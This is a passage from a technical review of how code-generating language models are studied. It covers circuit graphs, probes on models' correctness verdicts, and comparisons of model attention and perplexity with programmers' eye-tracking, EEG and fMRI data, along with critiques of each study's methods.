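with the attention weights held fixed at their values from the original run. Researchers then remove the weak links.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew a graph for every line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote and summarised each graph in a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how densely they were linked and how much influence came from the error terms. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the line was right. Its AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, compared with 0.51, 0.59 and 0.58 for the best of eight simpler methods.

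The labels came from GPT-4o, not from tests, so the classifier learned to predict how another model would label each line. He and colleagues also did not compare it with a classifier given only a line's length and position, although a graph may well grow with the amount of text before the line. When they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, its AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. They take this as evidence that some signs of error are common to all three languages, but for Python the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.55 or less, so most of what the classifier had learned was specific to the language.

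In one case, switching off a single feature also fixed a bug. The model had written `high = mid` in a binary search, which can make the loop run forever. With the feature off, it wrote `high = mid - 1`. A single chosen example does not show how often this works, or how many correct lines the same change would break.

### Finding the part that controls a verdict

Campos and colleagues explain distributed alignment search by comparing it to a debugger. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at a breakpoint, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run now produces the second run's output, that variable controls the output.

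A model has no named variable for "this program is correct", so the method has to learn which part of the hidden state to copy. It is a form of activation patching:

new state = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are a few directions, six in this study, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether `sum_odd` is correct and "No" when asked about the copy with `== 0`. Training adjusts R until copying the part of the hidden state along these directions from the second run into the first changes "Yes" to "No", with the rest of the first run's hidden state unchanged.

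Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge in one word whether each was correct. The judgments were mediocre, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect programs) of 57% to 74%. The researchers then tried to predict whether each judgment was right and, separately, whether each program was correct. The table shows the AUC of three predictors on the programming language used in training and on new ones. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its answer, and the six-direction probe uses only the directions in the model's activations that distributed alignment search found.

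| Model and predictor | Verdict, same language | Verdict, new language | Program, same language | Program, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, six-direction probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
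| gpt-oss, six-direction probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The six-direction probe transferred best to a new language when tested on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Its small size doesn't explain this, because probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language. The six-direction probe had no advantage for gpt-oss. At some of that model's layers, copying the six-direction part produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on the same part barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. These two results are compatible, because a state can control the model's answer without containing any sign that the answer is wrong.

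Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and tested them on BigCodeBench, every trained predictor of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell to an AUC between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Predictions about the programs themselves transferred better, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.66, close to those of predictors trained on BigCodeBench. But these predictors worked largely by recognising hard problems. Among programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64, and plain confidence scored best for Qwen3-Coder.

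Miglani and colleagues also found that hidden states gave little information about correctness beyond what the output probabilities gave. Among attempts at the same problem, a probe on DiffuCoder's hidden states had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a measure of the model's certainty about its tokens. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe did slightly worse than the certainty measure, with 0.677 against 0.703. The program's text does not show the output probabilities, but anyone with access to them can use them to estimate correctness without a probe.

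The best evidence that hidden states contain information about the particular program, and not only the problem, comes from gpt-oss. A probe could rank gpt-oss's programs for the same problem with an AUC of 0.77 in a language the probe had been trained on, but the AUC fell to 0.61 in a new language. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend using these signals to decide which problems need testing, not to choose among solutions to the same problem.

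## Eye-tracking comparisons of programmers and models

Programmers and models might also focus on the same parts of a program. To test this, researchers record where programmers look while they work on code, then compare this with a model's attention weights or attribution scores. Most of the models in these studies date from 2016 to 2023. One study tested two small commercial models from 2025, and none tested a current frontier model.

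### Recording where programmers look

An eye tracker measures where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes pause on one spot after another, and each pause, called a fixation, usually lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds. Researchers generally assume that a longer fixation means more mental processing, which *EyeLayer* (2026) calls the eye-mind assumption.

Researchers have to match screen positions to positions in the code to turn fixations into scores. Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, let developers read in an ordinary code editor and logged which lines were visible as the developers scrolled. People see several characters at once and trackers are slightly inaccurate, so the researchers also counted each fixation for the four characters on either side and for the lines directly above and below. In `sum_odd`, a fixation on the `%` would also count for most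 of `numbers` in the line above and for `total` in the line below.

A token's score is then its share of the viewing time:

score of token i = gᵢ / G

Here gᵢ is the time the person spent looking at token i, and G is the time spent looking at the whole program.

A cheaper alternative to eye tracking blurs the program and reveals only a few tokens around the mouse or cursor. A token's score is the share of time it was visible. Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023), in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, showed three tokens on either side and blurred everything again after three seconds without activity. They checked the method with questions that people could answer only by studying a known part of the code, such as how many brackets one expression contained. On average, 69.3% of the recorded attention fell on that part, which was typically two lines out of about 47. The method detects deliberate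 concentration, but people may read differently when they can't glance ahead.

Neither kind of score records the order in which people read. Two people who spent the same time on every token but read them in opposite orders would have identical scores. Programmers do not read code linearly and often return to the same elements, according to *EyeTrans* (2024). One of the most common movements in the gaze data that *EyeMulator* (2025) analyses is from a conditional to a loop, which in `sum_odd` would mean going from the `if` back up to the `for`.

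### Comparing two sets of scores

Most of the studies use Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the tokens by each set of scores and measures how far apart the ranks are:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of token i, and n is the number of tokens. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five tokens from `sum_odd`:

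| Token | Programmer's score | Rank | Model's score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sum_odd` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| `%` | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| `+=` | 0.20 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 |
| `for` | 0.15 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| `return` | 0.10 | 5 | 0.20 | 3 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. With so few tokens this could easily be luck, because 27 of the 120 possible orders for the model's scores would agree with the programmer at least as well. Longer programs give more reliable figures, but even a reliable 0.5 can hide an important difference, such as this model's low score for `+=`, the operation that builds the answer.

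### Naming and repairing Java methods

For *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021), Matteo Paltenghi and Michael Pradel collected 1,508 attention records from 91 people as they read blurred Java methods and chose names for them. They compared these with the attention of two models, a convolutional network from 2016 and a transformer from 2020. Both models had regular attention, which draws information from the tokens in general, and copy attention, which picks out tokens to reuse in the name.

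The table gives the correlations between models and people that Pradel (2023) reported in slides on *Thinking Like a Developer?*. The last column covers only methods that the model named with an F1 score of at least 0.5.

| Attention | All methods | Methods named fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
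| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |

The copy attention results are not very surprising, because a person naming a method looks for words that would suit the name, and copy attention learns to find the same words. The transformer's regular attention went partly to syntax, and the models mostly ignored strings, which people considered important. So the transformer looks fairly human or not human at all, depending on which attention weights one examines.

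Huber and colleagues compared the attention of developers and models during program repair. They gave 27 developers 16 short Java programs, each with one faulty line highlighted, and collected 98 valid sessions. The models were SequenceR, a recurrent network, and Recoder, a transformer that works on the syntax tree. The average correlation with developers' attention was 0.35 for SequenceR and 0.44 for Recoder, compared with 0.56 between pairs of developers. These averages are probably too high, because Huber and colleagues discarded every correlation that was not statistically significant, which removes mostly weak ones.

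SequenceR put 67.1% of its attention on the faulty line and Recoder put 12.7%, while the developers spent 36.8% of their time on it. Developers concentrated on operators, and neither model did. Two models can therefore have similar correlations with people while distributing their attention over the code very differently.

### Answering questions about a program

Paltenghi and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 25 developers over 92 sessions as they answered questions about five programs, each available in Python, C++ and C#. One question was what a chess-puzzle function returns for the input −13. Three open models answered the same questions, and the researchers scored each token by the highest attention weights it received in any head or layer.

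| Model | Correlation with developers | Answers at least partly right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 0.22 | 39.3% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 0.20 | 37.7% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.04 | 36.3% |

GPT-J had learned mainly from ordinary text, which may be why its attention was so unlike the developers'. Yet it answered nearly as many questions as the others. (Almost 70% of the developers' answers were at least partly right.)

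The study also tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Its method, follow-up attention, links two tokens if the same later tokens attend to one of them in one layer and to the other in the adjacent layer. The top three lines predicted from CodeGen's attention weights overlapped by 47% with the three that the developer was most likely to look at next, compared with 42.3% for predictions based on another developer's session.

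This doesn't mean that CodeGen reads more like a developer than other developers do, because a single session is a noisy guide to anyone else's reading, and the developers did better on rank correlation (0.56 against 0.49). Follow-up attention also worked well with only the network's first layers, and Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that it may need little more than the tokens' initial vectors. If so, the resemblance comes from simple relations between tokens and is almost no evidence of how CodeGen works out what a program does.

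### Summaries and task descriptions

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) used SHAP so that it could include closed models. SHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding parts of the input. The study compared these values with the gaze of 27 programmers who had written summaries of 68 Java methods. The models were GPT-4, StarCoder, Code Llama, a small summarising transformer, and GPT-3.5 with and without example summaries.

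No model's scores had a statistically significant correlation with gaze in more than 22% of the methods. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the scores had some relation to gaze. But many of the significant correlations were near 0.5 or −0.5, and their averages ranged from −0.33 to 0.01. The models agreed with one another far more, with significant correlations in about 85% of the methods. The models relied more than people did on comments, return values and literals, and less on calls to other methods.

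Li and colleagues averaged the gaze of everyone who had read a method, but did not report how well those programmers agreed with one another. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how closely a model could have matched them.

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the written descriptions of programming tasks instead of code, and did not record gaze. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, about 7 words out of 30 in each. Kou and colleagues then used 12 methods to find the most important words for six models: GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. For GPT-4, they could use only the two methods that alter the input.

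Kou and colleagues measured agreement between models and people with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Their main method replaced one word at a time with a guess by BERT and measured how much the model's program changed. With this method, alpha stayed below 0.3 for every model, and GPT-4's was 0.04 when they compared its top five words with the words people had marked. They conclude that language models do not reason about programming tasks as people do, and that very large models may have developed their own strategy.

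Their other results make GPT-4 look less unusual. With SHAP, its alpha for the top five words was 0.12, as high as any other model's. CodeParrot's alpha for its top ten words was 0.17 with SHAP and 0.48 with attention weights from its last layer. Both methods were compared with the same programmers' labels, so a low alpha may reflect the method more than the model. The words two people mark as essential may also differ from those they would look at while writing the program.

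### Predicting gaze, and two models from 2025

In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on gaze recordings so that its attention weights would match the time people spent looking at each word. (A later section covers how such training affects a model's other abilities.) They tested it on people whose recordings they had left out of training. The table shows Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves rather than their ranks.

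| Task | Programmers | Agreement among programmers | Model's agreement with programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Java code within a project | 10 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Summarising single Java methods | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Finding memory bugs in C | 21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The model can beat the figure for programmers because it predicts what people do in general, while each person has individual habits. In the first task, an individual's correlation with the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, depending on the person and the method. Gaze is therefore partly predictable from the code, but a model trained to imitate gaze can't show whether ordinary code models attend to the same words.

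Su and McMillan also asked GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the sequence of tokens a programmer would look at. When the programmers were reading code and the models had to predict five tokens, about 4% of GPT-5 Nano's predictions and 5% of Claude Haiku's were right, compared with 22% for the model trained on gaze. When the programmers were writing their summaries, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose to 17%, compared with 21% for the trained model.

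These are the only figures here for models from 2025, and unlike the other studies, they measure how well models guess where programmers will look. That is a separate skill from reading code the same way, and programmers might be bad at it too. Su and McMillan suggest that commercial models may look at different tokens from programmers, but this experiment didn't measure which tokens the two models relied on.

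### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure has the clearest effect, because several studies changed it while keeping the model and the people the same. Changing the measure raised the transformer's agreement with programmers from −0.20 to 0.47 in *Thinking Like a Developer?*, and CodeParrot's from 0.17 to 0.48. Attention weights and SHAP scores are both imperfect records of what a model uses (see the section on attribution), so there is little reason to expect them to agree.

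The task probably matters as well. When the faulty line is highlighted, people and repair models have the same obvious place to start, whereas a summary can draw on any part of a method. Programmers agreed with each other much less when looking for bugs in C than when summarising Java, so a correlation of 0.2 could be poor for one task and about as good as possible for another.

The researchers also counted different tokens. Li and colleagues left out brackets, semicolons and similar symbols. People seldom need to study these, so including them raises the agreement for any model that also gives them low scores. Leaving them out makes the test harder and may explain part of the gap between Li's results and Huber's. The studies also used different models, and none varied the task, model and measure separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

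### What agreement would show

People look for longer at code they find difficult, whether or not it is important. In a code-review experiment described in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), fixations were shorter when the code had less nesting, while the total review time did not depend on whether the code was correct. An expert may also need only a glance at an essential line. In `sum_odd`, `total = 0` is easy to recognise as the start of a running total, so it might get a low score even though the function would fail without it. (The next section covers studies that combine gaze with brain recordings.)

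A model can agree with programmers to some extent without understanding the program. A simple rule that scored names high and punctuation low would probably correlate with most people's gaze. To rule this out, researchers could compare scores only among tokens of the same kind, such as variable names, or check whether the model agrees with people better than a copy of it with random weights does.

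A model and a programmer may also use the same token for different purposes. Both might focus on the name `sum_odd`, but the programmer might use it to form a first guess and then check that guess against the code, while the model might go straight from the name to an answer. Their scores could still be nearly identical. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because a model could follow every step of a program correctly without distributing its attention as people do.

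### Agreement and better predictions

If people look at the parts of a program that matter, models that focus more on the same parts might give better answers. Paltenghi and Pradel found some support for this, as all four of their correlations were higher for methods that the model had named fairly well. Paltenghi and colleagues also found that InCoder's attention agreed with developers' more when both had answered correctly than when both were wrong, but they found no significant difference for CodeGen or GPT-J.

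Easy programs alone could produce this pattern. If a method only returns a variable called `name`, there is one obvious thing to look at, and both the person and the model will probably call the method `getName`. Longer methods have more places to look and are easier to misname. A fairer test would compare a model's right and wrong answers on the same program.

Comparisons between models give little support to the idea that closer agreement with programmers indicates a better model. Huber and colleagues suggest that it may for repair models, because earlier work had found Recoder, which agreed more closely, better than SequenceR. In their own experiment, though, Recoder fixed five of the 16 bugs and SequenceR fixed six. In Kou's study, CodeParrot had the highest agreement but solved 3.6% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67%, and its agreement score (alpha) never exceeded 0.20.

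Li and colleagues found no significant link between a model's agreement with gaze and the accuracy, completeness, conciseness or readability of its summaries. This is weak evidence against a link, because they included only cases with a significant correlation. Their published p-values imply that they included about 48 of 408 possible cases, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

Kou and colleagues also tried to explain individual errors. They examined 211 wrong programs by CodeGen and GPT-4, and judged that attention could explain the errors in 57 of them. In one, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's program required at least one "b". The words "followed by zero or more" were not among those that most influenced its output. But in 25 of the 57 cases, the model attended to the right word and still misused it. Asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen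 gave a high score to "bell" but wrote a function that calculates factorials.

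## Brain-recording comparisons of programmers and models

Brain recordings give more direct evidence of confusion and effort than gaze, which can't show whether a programmer lingers on a line because it matters or because it is confusing. Researchers have compared these recordings with the probabilities that code models assign to tokens and with the models' hidden states. The studies below used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

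### Perplexity, token by token

Perplexity, which the first section defined as the exponential of L, is easier to work out by hand in another form:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their product would be 0.0625. One divided by that is 16, and the perplexity is the cube root of 16, about 2.5. If the middle probability drops to 0.01, the product is 0.0025 and the perplexity rises to about 7.4.

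The perplexity of a single token is 1/p, so the middle token's perplexity went from 4 to 100. Averaging hides much of that jump, especially in a longer text. If the same token had been one of 50, the drop in its probability from 0.25 to 0.01 would have raised the perplexity of the whole text by only about 7%.

In *Does Language Model Surprisal Measure Code Comprehension?* (2020), Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan tested whether code to which a model assigns low probability is also harder for people. They compared code fragments with the same meaning but different surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. People took longer to give correct answers about the versions with higher surprisal. Because the meaning was the same, the delay can't be due to a harder problem. But the total time doesn't show which part of the code slowed people down, or whether it confused them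 or just took longer to read.

### Small patterns that confuse people

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, looked for confusion at particular places in a program. They used "atoms of confusion", short pieces of valid code that earlier experiments had found to slow people down and cause mistakes. Each one has a clearer version that does the same thing:

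| Pattern | Confusing version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Increment inside a sum | `int R = 3 + V1++;` | `int R = 3 + V1; V1++;` |
| Order of operations left implicit | `2 - 4 / 2;` | `2 - (4 / 2);` |
| Arithmetic used as a test | `V1 + 5 != 0` | `V1 != -5` |
| Loop without braces | `for (_) R++; R++;` | `for (_) { R++; } R++;` |
| Value overwritten at once | `R = 3; R = 2;` | `R = 2;` |

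In the first row, `V1++` adds 1 to `V1` only after the sum has used the old value. If `V1` is 4, `R` becomes 7, but a reader in a hurry may say 8.

The brain data came from an earlier experiment by Annabelle Bergum and colleagues, in which 24 programmers each worked out the results of 72 short Java snippets. An eye tracker followed their gaze while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded voltages on the scalp 500 times a second. The team found that confusing code produces a late frontal positivity, a rise in voltage over the front of the head that peaks about 600 milliseconds after the person looks at the code. The same response occurs when a sentence ends with a plausible but unexpected word.

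For each snippet, Abdelsalam and colleagues found when each person first looked at the confusing part, or at the matching part of the clearer version. They averaged the voltage at one electrode from 400 to 800 milliseconds after that, then averaged the results across the people who had seen that snippet, at most 12. They took Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's highest perplexity on any token in the same part of the code.

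The confusing parts had higher perplexity than their clearer counterparts. In one pair, the highest perplexity in the marked part was 1 in the clear version and 555 in the confusing one, while the perplexity of the whole snippet rose only from 20 to 26. The model's perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the strength of the brain response among the confusing snippets, but only 0.05 among the clear ones, which is no evidence of a link.

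A correlation of 0.47 is fairly high for such noisy recordings. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret, because the clearer code may have had too few surprising tokens for a correlation to show up. The published list also has only 11 kinds of pattern for the 72 pairs, so a few kinds that happened to score high on both measures could account for much of the result.

Abdelsalam and colleagues also used peaks in the model's perplexity to locate confusing code automatically. This method found 64% of the known confusing parts, but it marked almost as many places in the clearer snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115). The brain response at the marked places correlated with perplexity, at 0.37 in the confusing snippets and 0.31 in the clearer ones. For places that didn't overlap with a part marked by hand, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant.

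Both measures respond to broken expectations, which limits what the correlation can show. If `sum_odd` began with `total = 1`, a code model would probably give the `1` a low probability, and a programmer would probably notice it. That would be good evidence that both had learned how running totals usually start, but it wouldn't show whether either gave the right answer for the changed program.

Five smaller models, with 1.3 to 9 billion parameters, gave very similar results. Much larger models might not, because studies of ordinary language have found that beyond a certain size, models become worse at predicting how people read.

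### From a confusing line to a hard method

Even if perplexity can locate a confusing expression, it may not show which programs are hard to understand. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) found no reliable link between perplexity and how hard a program is to understand.

The main data came from an earlier study in which 63 developers and students read Java methods and answered questions about them. For 50 methods, the correlation between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's perplexity on the whole method and the share of wrong answers was 0.18 (p = 0.20). Using each method's highest peak instead of the average gave 0.23 (p = 0.10). For 20 Python and JavaScript functions whose outputs students had to predict, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.33, which were also not significant.

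These tests could easily have missed a modest link. A correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant with 50 methods, and about 0.45 with 20. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of a correlation does not prove that it is zero. Their largest test is more persuasive. It used 171 changes that code reviewers had requested to make a method easier to understand. The old version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

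Rong and colleagues give three explanations. One is that a few extreme tokens dominate the scores. In a typical category of token, such as variable names, the 95th percentile of perplexity was about 75 times the median. Some peaks fell on conditions and loops, where a reader might well struggle, but others fell on rare names, literal values, type names and punctuation. Tokens near the start of a method also score high because the model has little text to predict them from. In the example function, the name `sum_odd` appears near the start and would be hard to predict, yet it is probably the most helpful token to a human reader.

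Rong and colleagues also attribute the weak and inconsistent correlations to disagreement among readers. For half of the 50 methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were right. When they removed these methods, the correlations were still weak and inconsistent. The disagreement may matter less than they suggest, because a method that half of its readers get wrong may just be moderately hard. The small number of readers is at least as serious a problem. The study collected 428 evaluations, fewer than nine per method, so each method's score is only a rough estimate.

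Their remaining explanation is that perplexity depends on the model and on how it splits code into tokens. They compared nine models after removing the items on which people disagreed. For every model, median perplexity correlated positively with difficulty on the Java methods and negatively on the output-prediction task, where the correlations ranged from −0.06 to −0.64. Only 12 functions were left in the output-prediction task, so its correlations mostly show how unstable such a small sample is.

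These findings do not contradict the EEG result, because Abdelsalam and colleagues knew where the confusing code was, used very short snippets, and measured the response just after people looked at it. A score for a whole method combines the confusing spot with dozens of others. Rong and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity over single expressions or statements, and filtering out peaks that reflect only rare names or formatting.

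### The brain regions that respond to code

EEG shows when the brain responds but only roughly where. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely. It measures changes in blood flow, which increases in active regions, and divides the brain into voxels of a few cubic millimetres each. It is much slower than EEG, often taking about two seconds per image.

Two groups of brain regions were plausible candidates for processing code. The Multiple Demand system, at the front and top of the brain on both sides, is active during many demanding tasks, including mathematics, logic and holding information in memory. The language system, mostly on the left, responds when people understand or produce speech, text or signs, but responds little to mathematics or music. The two systems lie close together and their exact positions differ between people, so averaging recordings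 across many people can blur the two together.

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues therefore located both systems in each person (*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, 2020). Participants memorised the positions of squares on a grid, which activates the Multiple Demand system, and read sentences and lists of made-up words, which identifies the language system. Then 24 people worked out the results of short Python programs, and another 19 did the same with ScratchJr, a children's language that uses pictures instead of text.

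Predicting what a program returns involves understanding the code and then carrying out its steps. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (Srikant, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study for computer scientists, calls these comprehension and simulation. To separate them, the experiment also included the same problems in plain English. For `sum_odd`, the English version might ask for the sum of the odd numbers among 3, 4 and 5. The person does the same arithmetic without reading code, so any extra brain activity for the code version should come from understanding the code.

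The Multiple Demand system responded more strongly to code than to the English versions, in both programming languages and on both sides of the brain. General difficulty probably doesn't explain this, since people usually took longer over the English versions. The language system responded less to code than to English. It responded more strongly to Python than to made-up words, but did not clearly do so for ScratchJr. Ivanova and colleagues found no region that specialised in code. Outside the visual areas, every region that responded to code also responded to the memory task.

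Meaningful variable names made no measurable difference to the response of the brain's language system. Half of the Python programs had English names and half had Japanese ones, which most participants could not understand, and the average response was nearly the same. Programmers may still need good names, since these programs were only three to ten lines long and participants only had to work out a result, which doesn't depend on the variable names.

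Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 programmers averaging 11 years' experience. The study compared brain responses to real Python functions and to scrambled ones, in which the words and symbols of each line were in random order. The regions that responded more to real code overlapped most with those that the same people used for formal logic. The overlap with language regions was low, and it exceeded chance in only about half of the participants.

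Liu and colleagues could also tell from the pattern of brain activity whether someone was reading a function with a `for` loop or one with an `if`. A classifier was right 65% to 68% of the time using activity from the regions that responded to code, against 50% for guessing. It was right 56% of the time using activity from the early visual areas, so the appearance of the code explains only part of the result.

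Liu's study found activity mainly in the left hemisphere, while Ivanova's found a response to code in both hemispheres. The difference probably comes from the comparisons they used. Liu's study compared real code with scrambled code, which has no steps to carry out, so the comparison includes simulation as well as comprehension. Ivanova and colleagues found that the response to the content of the problems was stronger on the left.

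These results do not show that language models are unsuited to code. The brain's language system is a set of regions, whereas a language model is a network trained to predict text, and that training does not prevent its layers from learning to do logic or arithmetic.

### Reading program properties from brain activity

Knowing that a brain region is active doesn't reveal what it represents. In *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues trained probes on Ivanova's earlier Python recordings, much as other researchers train probes on models' hidden states.

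Each of the 24 people had seen 72 items, of which 48 were programs and 24 were the English versions. For each person and each brain system, the researchers put the activity of about 1,000 voxels into a vector b and fitted a linear map to some property y of the program:

predicted y = w · b + c

With far more voxels than programs, many choices of w would fit the data perfectly by accident. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which chooses w and c to make this quantity small:

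Σ (y − w · b − c)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They fitted the map on all but one block of the scan, tested it on the remaining block, and repeated this for every block. For comparison, they did the same with randomly shuffled labels.

The Multiple Demand system and the language system both carried information about whether a program had a loop or a condition, whether it handled text or numbers, how many tokens it contained and how many steps it took to run. Programs of almost the same length can take very different numbers of steps. For example, calling `sum_odd` on a range of 1,000 numbers takes far more steps than calling it on a range of 10. The number of steps was easier to predict from the Multiple Demand system than from the language system. Within the Multiple Demand system, it was also easier to predict than the number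 of tokens.

The visual system did about as well overall, presumably because loops, conditions and long programs look different on the page. To test whether the other systems improved predictions, Srikant and colleagues compared maps that used only visual activity with maps that also used one of the other systems. Adding the Multiple Demand system improved predictions of all the main properties, while adding the language system helped only with control flow and the number of tokens.

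The result for the number of steps a program runs is the most interesting, because it concerns what the program does, not how it looks. But it doesn't show that these regions hold anything like an execution trace. Programs with more steps usually take more mental effort, and the researchers had identified the Multiple Demand system by its stronger response to a harder memory task. A linear map could therefore predict the number of steps fairly well from a region that tracked only effort.

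### Matching brain activity to code models

Srikant and colleagues then replaced the program properties with representations from eight models. Two of these only counted words. The others were small neural networks, including CodeBERT, CodeBERTa, CodeGPT and CodeTransformer. The researchers used a linear map to predict a model's vector for a program from a person's brain activity for that program. They then ranked the programs by their distance from the predicted vector and scored the prediction by how near the top the correct program came.

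Results for both brain systems beat the shuffled-label baseline for every model. A second, much harder baseline gave each token a fixed random vector and added up the vectors in each program. It captures which tokens are present but not their order, and involves no learning.

The Multiple Demand system matched only CodeBERTa, CodeTransformer and a word-counting model significantly better than it matched the random vectors. The word-counting model also ignores order, so only two of the eight results suggest that the match depends on more than which tokens a program contains. The language system matched the models no better than it matched the random vectors.

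Srikant and colleagues suggest that the programs were too simple. If every program with a loop contains the word `for`, a list of tokens is enough to identify the programs with loops. The random vectors predicted the program properties very well. Longer programs, in which the same tokens do different jobs, would make a fairer test.

The researchers found another sign of a link when they ranked the properties by how easy they were to predict. The order for the Multiple Demand system matched the order for CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and CodeTransformer, while the order for the language system matched that for the random vectors and one word-counting model. The researchers take this as a hint that the Multiple Demand system represents more than tokens. The evidence is weak because the ranking covered only a handful of properties, and short lists can easily agree by chance.

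### Writing code in the scanner

Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, studied people writing, using brain recordings from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 23 students had a minute each to answer nine C++ questions and nine questions in English prose, typing on a keyboard built to work inside the scanner. One C++ task was to write a function that returns true if a number is positive.

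The scanner took an image every 0.8 seconds. For each image, Karas and colleagues gave a model the question and what the student had typed so far, and recorded a vector from inside the model. They then used ridge regression to predict each voxel's activity from these vectors, the opposite direction from the 2022 study. They tested six models from the CodeGemma, DeepSeek and StarCoder2 families, each with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

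For each person, Karas and colleagues averaged the correlation between predicted and recorded activity over the 10,000 voxels where it was highest. Depending on the model, this average was 0.54 to 0.58 for code and 0.46 to 0.49 for prose. The advantage for code may be real, but it is not yet established for programmers in general. When they compared code and prose person by person, the p-value was 0.060. Their main tests gave p-values below 0.00000000000001, but those tests treated 25 settings of the analysis as separate observations, although all 25 used the same recordings.

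The size of the correlations is also misleading. The researchers trained each map on 90% of the images and tested it on the rest, usually 68 or 69 images, or less than a minute of recording. They then averaged the correlations for the best 10,000 of about 131,000 voxels. Picking the best voxels would give an average of about 0.23 even if the model's vectors had nothing to do with the brain, assuming that successive images were independent. Because brain activity changes slowly, the images are not independent, and the average from chance alone could be a good deal higher.

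Code might also be easier to predict than prose for simpler reasons. Code is more repetitive, and the models' vectors for code could be compressed further than those for prose without losing much. The vectors also contain information about the length of the student's answer so far, and therefore roughly how much of the minute has passed. If people coding in the scanner first plan and then type more steadily, a linear map could use that pattern without using the code's meaning.

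Some findings do not fit the idea that models and good programmers think alike. Students whose brain activity was easier to predict did not get significantly more of the coding questions right. The right frontal pole, a region linked to planning and combining information, contained more of the best-predicted voxels than any other region, but this was nearly as true for prose. Predictions tended to be worse for students who deleted more of their code (correlation −0.53), perhaps because a partly abandoned answer is a poor record of what the student was thinking.

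### Why a match does not show a shared process

A linear map can relate two systems that do quite different things, provided that they vary together. Here is an invented example, using `sum_odd` on lists of three lengths:

| Length of list | Activity in one brain region | One number in the model's hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 60 |

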